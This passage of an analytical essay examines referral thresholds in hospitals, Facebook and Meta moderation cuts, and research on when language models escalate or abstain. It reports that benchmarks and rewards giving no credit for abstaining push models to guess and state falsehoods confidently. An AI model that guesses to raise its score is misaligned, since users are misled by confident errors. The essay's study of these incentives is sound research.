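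Another Australian hospital, the Alfred in Melbourne, studied what its emergency team did on arrival to find a way to reduce calls, which had risen from an average of 11 a day in 2012 to 14.5 in 2014. Bergmeir, Bilgrami and colleagues (2017), in *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service*, searched the records of 13,656 calls for recurring combinations of cause and treatment. The most common was low blood pressure treated with fluid through a drip. At each patient's first call, 70% of those with low blood pressure alone received fluid, compared with 13% of the others.

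The researchers proposed letting ward nurses start the fluid without calling the team. The exceptions were patients on the respiratory ward, those admitted with a heart problem, and those under the heart failure team, who had been much less likely to receive fluid. The researchers applied this rule to the records of 12,938 later calls and found that it would have removed 68.7% of the calls for low blood pressure and 19.6% of all calls.

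Workload prompted this study, but Bergmeir and colleagues identified a kind of case in which the experts usually did the same thing, rather than picking a number of calls and raising the limits until they reached it. An operator of an AI system could likewise look for questions to which reviewers nearly always give the same answer, and let the assistant give that answer. Conflicting rotas might qualify, but the widow's question probably would not, because reviewers would answer it differently for different residents.

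These results come only from a model, however. Of the 2,091 patients in the later records whose first call was for low blood pressure, 403 (19.3%) would have received fluid under the rule that the team had not given them. For over half of these, the team had only given advice. Bergmeir and colleagues describe them as a lower-risk group and expect no adverse effects from the rule, but past records can't show how these patients would have fared. Like a yield based on corrections, the method also doesn't count any benefit from a visit in which the expert looked carefully and decided to do nothing.

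### Midwives with too many patients

Referral thresholds can change without a target. *Gatekeepers at Work* (2017) examined 16,355 births over five years in the delivery unit of a large British teaching hospital. Midwives there look after each mother and call in a doctor if the birth needs forceps, a vacuum pump or an emergency caesarean. They earn a fixed salary, so referring more or less doesn't change their pay. The number of mothers per midwife varied widely because most births can't be scheduled.

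The researchers compared very quiet periods, with 0.39 patients per midwife, with very busy ones, with 1.90. When the unit was busy, mothers with more complex needs, meaning those whose labour the hospital had induced with drugs, were 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery, and mothers whose labour had started by itself were 28.8% less likely to receive an epidural, a pain-relieving injection in the back. An epidural requires an anaesthetist and then at least half an hour of a midwife's undivided attention. The researchers used statistical methods meant to account for patients not receiving these treatments at random. They describe the effects of workload as comparable to those of leading medical risk factors such as diabetes in the mother.

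Busy midwives therefore saved time by passing more of the difficult cases to doctors and providing fewer epidurals, an optional service, in the straightforward ones. The extra referrals raised the average cost of a complex birth by about £61, or 2.6%, while the drop in epidurals lowered the cost of a simpler one by about £200, or 8.7%. The study doesn't establish that the extra referrals were wrong, since a midwife with two women in labour may be right to call a doctor sooner than she would with one. The researchers consider their findings consistent with too much treatment at both extremes of workload, and they suggest evening it out.

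This is the opposite of what happens under a cap, and the difference depends on who is short of time. A midwife can refer more when she is busy only if a doctor is free to take over. When the second tier is full, referrals fall. Research cited in the study found this in intensive care units, where patients were less likely to get a bed as occupancy rose. If a referral rate moves after a manager introduces a target, the manager should check whether either tier became busier at the same time. Care workers who use an AI system get tired even though the software doesn't, and on a busy evening they may send more questions to a nurse or stop waiting for her replies.

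### A blunt target that seems to have saved lives

From December 2004, England's four-hour rule required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay the equivalent of $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, about twice what it earned on average for treating a patient.

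The target was about time, but it also affected referrals from the emergency department to the wards. Suppose a patient with chest pain has been there for three hours and fifty minutes, and the doctor expects a blood result in another half hour. She would normally wait for the result before deciding whether he needs a bed, but the target gives her a reason to admit him now, because admission ends the period it measures. A patient with the same symptoms who had arrived an hour later could wait for the result and might then go home.

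Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that this did happen. The rule applied everywhere, which left no unaffected hospitals for comparison, and they had no systematic records of waiting times from before 2004, so they relied on a large spike in the number of patients who left just before the four-hour mark. They used the rest of the distribution of waiting times to estimate how long patients would have waited without the rule, then compared the treatment and survival of the patients it affected.

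The affected patients waited 21 minutes, or 8%, less. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. The additional admissions involved little further treatment, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that they were just "placeholders" for meeting the target. The extra admissions still raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

Doctors admitted patients they would otherwise have sent home, which is a clear distortion if the standard is a correct referral threshold. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, mainly because many more patients had died of other causes by then. The number of deaths avoided had fallen only slightly. Gruber and colleagues report the same 21 minutes and 14% in the version they published in 2023.

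They also tried to find out whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. The rule's effect on waits varied with the severity of patients' conditions, as did the fall in deaths, while its effect on admissions was similar. When they compared times when the wards were more and less crowded, the effect on admissions varied, but the effect on waits hardly did and the fall in deaths stayed about the same. This suggests that the shorter waits saved lives. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers describe this last step as strong but not causal evidence.

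The main estimate also assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through before the four-hour mark were similar to those they didn't hurry. Otherwise, the comparison would partly reflect which patients doctors chose. Gruber and colleagues found few meaningful differences in the characteristics that hospitals record, but doctors may notice things about a patient that they don't record.

If the result is right, a crude target can do more good than harm even if it distorts individual decisions. But the four-hour rule had advantages that a referral-rate target lacks. A shorter wait is good for nearly every emergency patient, whereas a lower referral rate helps some people and harms others. Emergency departments had also received no direct payment for shortening waits, so the rule may have corrected a neglect. And its side effect was that doctors admitted too many patients, which cost money.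 A rule that made them send too many patients home might have had very different results.

A care-home network might similarly do well to promise that a nurse will answer within ten minutes, even if some answers are less thorough, because the care worker will have to say something to the distressed resident soon. Gruber and colleagues could judge the four-hour rule because England records when emergency patients die, but the network has no comparable record for judging answers to the widow's question.

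## What happened when content moderation had to cut the cost of human review?

Content moderation is a closer comparison for an AI system with a referral threshold than call centres or hospitals, where a person usually decides whether to refer a case. On Facebook, software has for years scored posts and used the scores to choose which ones human reviewers see. Many of the posts also raise questions of value, such as whether a joke about a religion attacks its followers. Leaked documents show what the company's staff considered when they had to make human review cheaper.

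### The path of a post

According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's software may remove a post when it is nearly certain that the post breaks a rule. It ranks less certain cases for human reviewers by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. According to VentureBeat, posts that users report go into the same queue as posts that the software finds. Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, writes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company may show a post to fewer people if it might be hate speech but the software isn't confident enough to remove it. Users can appeal when Facebook removes their posts.

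The table gives invented figures for 100,000 posts, of which reviewers have time for 2,000. The score is the software's estimate of the chance that a post is hate speech under the company's rules.

| Score | What happens | Posts | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | The software removes the post | 1,000 | 980 |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | Fewer people see the post, and a reviewer checks it | 2,000 | 1,500 |
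| 0.20 to 0.60 | The post stays up unless someone reports it or it spreads fast | 5,000 | 1,750 |
| Below 0.20 | The post stays up, and the software may close any report about it | 92,000 | 920 |

This system has two thresholds, an upper one for removal and a lower one for referral to a person. Its score estimates how likely a post is to be a violation, whereas the care-home assistant's score estimates how unsettled a question is. The most doubtful posts therefore score near 0.5. If a budget cut leaves reviewers time for only 1,700 posts, the lower threshold has to rise until 300 posts drop out of the queue. Those posts score just above 0.60 and are the most doubtful ones that reviewers had been seeing. In practice, a doubtful post that spreads quickly or threatens serious harm could stay in the queue.

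Some disputed posts score much higher. Rosen says Facebook needs a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one could harm people who condemn abuse or describe abuse they have suffered. Their posts contain the same words as the abuse.

### The cost note of August 2019

*As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*, by Aryan, Mukul and Singh (Indian Express, November 2021), describes an internal note that a Facebook employee wrote on 6 August 2019 about controlling the cost of hate-speech review. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed the note to the American financial regulator, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies of her documents. Facebook was spending over $2 million a week on reviewing hate speech, and nearly three-quarters of that went on content that users or others had already reported. It had planned to cut the cost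 of this review capacity by 15% by the end of June 2019, or about $300,000 a week at that level of spending.

By August, the author expected more cuts and wrote that "cost reductions are coming no matter what we do". The question was how far the team could cut and still be able to review reports and look for hate speech itself. The author proposed three ways to save money:

- review fewer user reports
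- review fewer posts found by the software
- review fewer appeals

The author wrote that "at best 25%" of reviews of reported content led to action against the post. He or she suggested ignoring "benign user reports" and asking users to think harder before they requested a second review.

According to Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*, the same note said that hate speech was Facebook's most expensive moderation problem, though not the one with the most posts to review, because the company had to staff its queues with speakers of local languages around the world. Reported content took 74.9% of the money. Thalen also writes that the note contained no dollar amounts, which conflicts with the Indian Express account. However, ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* supports the dollar figure, quoting the Wall Street Journal as putting the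 cost of human reviewers at $2 million a week in 2019.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, told the Indian Express that the note did not advocate cutting the budget for removing hate speech and that the company had made no such cuts. It said its teams had spent more hours on hate speech every year. In the note, according to the company, staff were considering how to work more efficiently so that they could remove more hate speech, and every company looks for more efficient ways to pursue its priorities. Meta said that over the past decade it had built technology to find, rank and remove violating content, so it no longer relied only on user reports. In the previous two years it had also hired more people with knowledge of particular languages, countries and topics. They were among more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, with review teams at over 20 sites covering 70 languages,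 20 of them Indian. Meta did not answer a question about how much it spent each year on reviewing hate speech or how that had changed since 2019.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The note took the cuts as given and discussed where they should fall, which is not quite the same as advocating them. Hours can also rise while costs fall, and the note did discuss doing the same work more cheaply. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the note's statement that the team needed to cut "a significant amount of our current capacity" to fund new initiatives. The note is good evidence that a cost target led staff to propose reviewing fewer reports, but it doesn't establish that Facebook achieved the 15% cut.

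### What a 25% action rate can mean

At an action rate of 25%, three-quarters of the reviews of reported content led to no action. On the note's figures, Facebook was spending roughly $1 million a week on these reviews, if they cost about as much as the others. Some of that money was probably wasted. In a later explanation of how it ranks content, Meta says that reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and often too much of it on posts that were minor or clearly within the rules.

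Reviewers may also take no action because a case is hard. They may not know whether a word is a slur in a particular dialect, or whether a post mocks a group or the people who hate it. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 reports with the same action rate.

| Reports | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations, all removed | 250 | 200 |
| Hard cases | 0 | 500, of which reviewers remove 50 |
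| Frivolous reports, with no action | 750 | 300 |
| Action rate | 25% | 25% |

Suppose Facebook closes the 500 reports that are least likely to lead to action. In the first set, all 500 are frivolous, so it misses no violations and the action rate rises to 50%. In the second, it closes the 300 frivolous reports and 200 of the hard ones. If a tenth of the hard ones would have led to removal, 20 violations stay up, and the action rate rises to 46%. A manager who saw only the action rates would think both changes worked about equally well.

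Halving the reviewers' work would lose 20 removals and 180 decisions that hard posts could stay. The action rate, like the care-home network's yield based on corrections, doesn't count decisions to leave things as they are. Neither account of the note divides the 75% into frivolous and hard reports. In using the word "benign", the author assumes that someone can tell them apart before a person reads them.

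Reviewers also leave posts up by mistake. In *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, Osofsky gives Facebook's response to 49 items that the news organisation ProPublica believed were hate speech. On review, Facebook found that 28 of them broke its rules, and it apologised. ProPublica had picked items that it thought Facebook had got wrong, so they are weak evidence of the usual error rate, but they show that a report that led to no action may still have been valid.

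The action rate also depends on what reviewers do when they can't decide. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered a post that two reviewers had wrongly removed under the rules on dangerous people and organisations. Meta told the Board that under those rules it removes a post when the user's intention is unclear. If reviewers of the second set of reports did the same, they would remove all 500 hard posts, and the action rate would be 70% instead of 25%, with the mistaken removals counted as successes. Meta could not explain why the two reviewers had gone wrong, because moderators don't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the post. Without those reasons, a manager has little evidence of why an action rate is low.

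### Better statistics from fewer reviews

In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal (in an article partly republished by Fox Business as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*) cited internal documents showing that two years earlier Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the company more dependent on automated enforcement and made that enforcement look more successful in its public statistics.

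The statistic most open to this effect is the proactive detection rate, the share of removed content that Facebook found before a user reported it. Suppose software finds 900 of the posts that Facebook removes and user reports lead to another 300. The proactive rate is 75%. If the company halves its review of reports and, as a result, removes only 150 posts that users reported, the rate rises to 86%, although the software has found no more posts than before.

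Rosen writes that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. Facebook employees estimated in March 2021 that automated systems removed posts accounting for 3–5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true. If 1,000 hateful posts each get the same number of views, and Facebook removes 40 that its software found and one that a user reported, the proactive rate is nearly 98% and 959 posts are still up.

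Some of the rise in the proactive rate must have come from better software, because Facebook had relied mainly on user reports in 2016. The Journal's account doesn't give the share that came from reviewing fewer complaints.

Rosen replied that the proactive rate doesn't measure what Facebook misses, and that people should judge the company by prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, explains that Facebook takes a sample of the content people see and has reviewers label it. The sample includes posts that nobody reported and the software did not flag, so closing more reports can't by itself improve the figure. Prevalence was about 0.10% in the third quarter of 2020 and had halved to about 0.05%, or five views per 10,000, by the time Rosen wrote.

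This is a good answer to the charge that Facebook was relying on a flattering statistic, because prevalence should have risen if the company had stopped dealing with hate speech. But showing a doubtful post to fewer people lowers prevalence without anyone deciding whether the post breaks the rules. A worldwide average can also hide a problem in one country. Aryan and colleagues cite an internal document from July 2020 that noted a "marked increase" in anti-Muslim rhetoric in India over the previous 18 months, though they don't show that the cost cuts caused it.

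### Reports that nobody read

In March 2020, when the pandemic left Facebook short of moderators, it warned users that no person would review some of their reports. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* found that Facebook was still closing some reports without human review in 2023. If software judged a report to be lower risk, the user might get a message saying that Facebook couldn't review it because of the high volume of reports. Meta said it considered how serious the threat was likely to be and how many people might see the content. It declined to say how many reports went without human review.

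The Axios journalist had reported several anti-transgender comments under their own post. Facebook removed none of them, replying to some reports that the comments broke no rules and to others that it was not reviewing the report. After the journalist contacted its press office, the company removed all but three of the comments for breaking its rules. It had answered the report of at least one removed comment with the message about high volume. Most users can't ask the press office. The case shows that software can wrongly treat a valid report as one that doesn't need a person, though a few comments on one post can't show how often this happens.

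Users who got the message at least learned that nobody had looked at their report, whereas users who hear that a post breaks no rules will assume that somebody checked. This is close to the open rationing described earlier for the care-home network, but Meta would not say how many reports it turned away, so outsiders can't tell how strict the threshold was.

By November 2024, Meta was saying publicly that software decides some user reports without human review. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, Meta publishes figures on reports that lead to removals or local restrictions, both from users and from "trusted flaggers", organisations with officially recognised expertise. These figures don't show how many of the other reports a person read.

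### Higher thresholds since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes. In December 2024 it had removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists several changes, which affected referral in different ways.

Meta raised the upper threshold, the confidence its software needed before removing a post, and in some cases required more than one layer of review. It also began using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on posts more likely to break them. For less severe violations, Meta relied more on user reports and looked for fewer posts itself. This moved neither threshold, but whether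 a post was considered at all depended more on whether a user reported it.

Other changes concerned only policy. Community Notes let users add context to misleading posts, which gives Meta a different way to respond. In March 2026, Meta changed its rules to remove content about Antifa and QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, only when it comes with signs of a threat. Either change could affect the number of removals even if every threshold stayed the same.

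Meta reported that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. The digital-rights group SMEX objects that mistakes fell because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 850 correctly and 150 by mistake. Meta then raises the threshold for removal, and the software removes 600 posts, 540 correctly and 60 by mistake. Mistakes have fallen by 60%, but the software also leaves up 310 violating posts that it used to remove. If people review those posts, little may be lost, but if nobody does, Meta has reduced mistaken removals by missing more violations.

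Meta's prevalence figures suggest that the trade-off did limited harm overall. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in early 2025, but bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the rise in violent and graphic content to its work on reducing mistakes. Meta also restored fewer posts on appeal, but fewer removals would lead to fewer appeals even if the software were no more accurate.

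Later in 2025, Meta began publishing its worldwide "enforcement precision", the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. This is another kind of yield, and it doesn't count misses. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta describes the first of these results, for the third quarter of 2025, more flatteringly, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Precision was about 90% at the time, according to Social Media Today. Both figures can be true because Meta removes only a small share of what people post.

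Prevalence remains the better check for missed violations, though it depends on the people who label the sample. Meta thought that an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 came from changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta has also started using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same kinds of posts as the enforcement software, the prevalence estimate could leave them out too.

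### Fewer reviewers in 2026

In March 2026 Meta said that it would reduce its use of outside contractors for moderation (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). It promised to introduce more advanced AI across its apps only once the systems consistently did better than its current methods. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the 90% as a share of review requests rather than of staff. Language models would handle that share for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality. In its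 tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

These results may well be right, and if they are, many users are better off. But total mistakes can fall while mistakes on disputed posts rise. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a test set, 80 on routine posts and 20 on disputed ones. If software makes 47 mistakes on the routine posts and 40 on the disputed ones, it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total but twice as many on disputed posts. Meta has not given separate figures for the two kinds of post.

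It is also unclear what counts as a mistake on a disputed post. When Meta measures precision, it may have two people label an item and a third decide if they disagree. The disputed item then counts as right or wrong, even though one of the three reviewers thought otherwise. This gives a usable accuracy figure, but it discards the disagreement an operator would need to see to refer unsettled cases.

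Employees describe more trouble than the averages suggest. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays accounts that staff gave the Guardian in November 2026. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. The employees said AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed. Users also found it harder to get these mistakes fixed, and one employee said even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case. Meta rejected the description and said people could appeal. The employees spoke anonymously and may have feared for their jobs, and their accounts don't give an error rate.

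Meta still uses people for certain kinds of decision, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*, a Romanian report on the March announcement. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* records that the Board has, for the first time, taken up Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Reserving a whole category of decisions for people is a form of fixed standard, but it doesn't protect a disputed joke that doesn't lead to a disabled account.

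## Do the referral thresholds of AI systems show the same effects?

At Facebook, engineers chose the scores at which software removed a post or passed it to a person. A language model can decide for itself whether to answer a request or ask for help, in which case nobody has written down a threshold. Researchers can still estimate it from the cases the model hands over. They have mostly used questions with a recorded answer, so their experiments show more about how easily a threshold moves than about whether a model would refer the widow's question to a nurse.

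### Eight models and a choice to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran the most detailed of these experiments. They tested eight language models, two from each of four families, on decisions that people had already made. In the four main tasks, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

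In each test, the model first read a case, usually with a hint such as "91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans", and made a prediction. It then either acted on the prediction or escalated the case to a person. The hints covered a range of accuracy levels, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

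Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but the thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the line for the model's escalation rate stays above 50% even when the predictions are always right. Neither size nor family explained the differences. GPT-5-nano is smaller than GPT-5-mini and had a higher threshold (91%), but the smaller Qwen model had a lower threshold than the larger one (56% against 81%).

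Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and 91% is right if it is about eleven times as bad. The models had no information at this stage about how bad either was, so neither threshold was a mistake. But a care-home network that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would change its referral policy drastically without anyone deciding to. With a referral-rate target, the operator would at least notice the change, because referrals would suddenly drop, but would not learn which policy suited the residents.

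DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the tests without hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. An operator could set the right overall referral rate for this model and still receive too many of those loan applications and too few of those comments.

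### How far the threshold moves

The researchers then tried to move two of the models towards a chosen threshold. They assumed that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75% under the cost rule. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and a statement of the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
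| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The cost statement alone helped GPT-5-mini a lot, but it hardly affected the Qwen model unless the model could also reason at length. The results for longer reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint and apply the cost rule to it. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, even on film ratings, which the training had left out. When the researchers removed the hint, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. It did the same arithmetic with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This caused few errors at extreme cost ratios, where almost any accuracy leads to the same choice, but when an error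 cost four times as much as an escalation, only 48–68% of the model's choices were correct.

So the method that worked best needs someone to supply an accuracy figure, and nobody can supply one for the widow's question.

Because the threshold follows the stated penalty for errors so closely, an operator could also easily tune it to a referral budget. Suppose a penalty ratio of 10 produces 1,500 referrals a day in the care homes, whose nurses can handle 980. The operator could try 8, then 6, and so on until referrals fall to a number the nurses can handle. The final setting would look like a judgement about how bad errors are, even though the operator chose it to suit the staff rota. The experiment shows that operators could do this, but not that any of them do.

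The experiment also doesn't measure how unsettled a value question is. A hotel cancellation is hard to predict because the model has no information about the guest's plans, and no value is in dispute. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a value question, but the study compares the model's prediction with a single recorded label, so a comment that split the crowd-workers almost evenly counts the same as one they all agreed on.

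### Moral dilemmas

An appendix to the study tests scenarios closer to value questions, taken from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, such as two elderly pedestrians or three passengers. Content filters kept the two GPT-5 models out of this test. The other six models each escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas. Removing the hint changed the rate by about ten percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by three or less for the others.

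DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognise dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. They may be right, but the test included no settled moral questions for comparison, so the models may have been reacting to the deaths. The choices were also hard to predict. Even with hints, the models were right only 61–70% of the time. For five of the six, that was below their implicit threshold on the main tasks. But the smaller Qwen model escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though its accuracy of 61% was above its threshold of 56%, so low accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the escalations.

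Whatever the cause, a model that escalates nearly every dilemma doesn't help an operator choose among them. If the nurses could take only a tenth of the dilemmas, the operator would need some other score to choose which ones.

One candidate is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models 14 choices between two patients, repeating each choice 60 times per model. About 17% of people's earlier answers to the same choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6% of the models' answers. The models also rarely took an option such as flipping a coin when offered one. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision, though it didn't fully reproduce the human pattern.

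Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It escalated about 98% or more of the self-driving dilemmas, but only 0.2% of its kidney answers departed from the majority choice. A referral system based on the model's own decision to escalate would send the nurses almost every dilemma, while one based on variation in its answers would send almost none. The two results are compatible, since the dilemmas differ and flipping a coin is not the same as asking a person, but they show that the number of referrals can depend heavily on the measure an operator picks. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

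### What a grader teaches a model to refer

A developer can also shape the threshold in training. Suppose a grader, either a person or a program, deducts 0.1 points when the care-home assistant refers a question and 1 point when it gives an answer that the grader marks as wrong. The assistant loses the fewest points on average by referring every question where its answer would have more than a 10% chance of being marked wrong.

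| Question and method of grading | Expected cost of answering | Cost of referring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question with a 30% chance of error | 0.30 | 0.10 | Refer |
| Contested question, and the grader accepts any defensible answer | 0 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 55–45 split, and the grader compares the majority answer with one random person's view | 0.45 | 0.10 | Refer |
| 55–45 split, and the grader compares the majority answer with the majority label | 0 | 0.10 | Answer |

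If the grader accepts any defensible answer about the widow's husband, the assistant can't get a bad mark for answering, so even a tiny penalty for referring gives answering the better score. The grader's tolerance is reasonable in itself, but it makes the most open questions seem the safest to answer.

Lowering the penalty for referrals would not make the assistant refer value questions. Suppose that 1,000 training questions include 600 easy factual ones with a 2% chance of error, 200 hard factual ones with a 30% chance, and 200 contested value questions on which the grader accepts any defensible answer. If the penalty for a referral is 0.1, the assistant refers only the 200 hard questions, a referral rate of 20%. If the developer cuts the penalty to 0.01, the assistant also refers the 600 easy questions, but still none of the contested ones. The referral rate is then 80%, and a manager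 who saw that figure would probably not suspect that the assistant was referring no value questions.

Now suppose that 55% of care workers would change the subject and 45% would tell the resident the truth, and the assistant gives the majority answer. If the grader compares this answer with the view of one randomly chosen care worker, it marks the answer wrong 45% of the time, and the assistant learns to refer the question. If the grader uses the majority view as the label, it always marks the answer right, and the disagreement disappears from the training data.

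Labels often come from a vote among a few people, which preserves more of the disagreement than one might expect. The majority of three randomly chosen care workers would contradict the assistant's answer about 43% of the time. The panel would need more than 160 members before the chance of this fell below 10%. If the split were more lopsided, the minority view would rarely win even on a much smaller panel.

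Comparing answers with individual opinions also has a drawback, because it treats every difference of opinion alike, however minor. If residents split 55–45 over custard or ice cream, the assistant would learn to refer that choice to a senior nurse.

The penalty for a referral also determines how much disagreement leads the assistant to refer a question. When there are two possible answers and the grader uses individual opinions, a penalty of 0.1 means that the assistant refers a question if the minority exceeds 10%. At 0.46, the assistant answers even when opinion is split 55–45. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar relationship for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one, where the threshold falls as the penalty for handing over rises. A developer who raises the penalty until referrals fit a budget is therefore also deciding, perhaps without realising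 it, how many people must dissent before a person sees the question.

### Scores that reward guessing

The figures in this example are invented, but there is good evidence that scoring changes how often models decline to answer factual questions. Declining, or abstaining, differs slightly from referral because nobody has to take over, but the model faces the same choice of whether to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Abstaining on these tests earns the same score as an error, so guessing raises a model's expected score however small its chance of being right. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that developers optimise models for such tests and that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently.

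Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then tested how the choice of score could affect a developer's decision to adopt a safeguard called a consistency check, in which a model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the check cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers also tried a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer, and stated the rule in the prompt. Under this rule, Gemini scored 0.55 with the check and 0.46 without it. Three other leading models showed the same pattern. The experiment doesn't measure how often developers have actually rejected such a check because of its effect on accuracy.

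Two training studies give more direct evidence. A common reward gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an admission of uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that also gives one point for admitting uncertainty. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training with this reward. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a harder one. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Among the questions it answered in the first test, the share it got right rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

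*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. A developer could adjust this reward to aim for a particular abstention rate.

### The same standard on paper

Making a model follow a particular standard seems to be harder than changing how often it abstains. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points, although it should have risen.

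The wording around the threshold affected abstention far more than the threshold itself. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the models' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in the prompt, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Without the added line, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10% at the same stated threshold of 75%. An operator with a referral-rate target could therefore try different wordings until one produced the rate it wanted, while its documents still listed a fixed threshold of 75%. An auditor who read only those documents would not see that the operator was working to a quota.

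The change also might not affect the least unsettled questions first, unlike in the worked example of the two days. Across the five thresholds that Moon tried, the models made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one.

Results from small models may overstate the problem. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

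Moon also got orderly results when a separate program, not the model, decided whether to answer. The program compared an estimate of the model's chance of being right with the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. But the estimate has to be calibrated on questions with known answers, which value questions lack, and the calibration may not carry over to other questions. When Moon calibrated the estimate on one set of questions and applied it to another, the results at the 75% threshold were worse than never answering.

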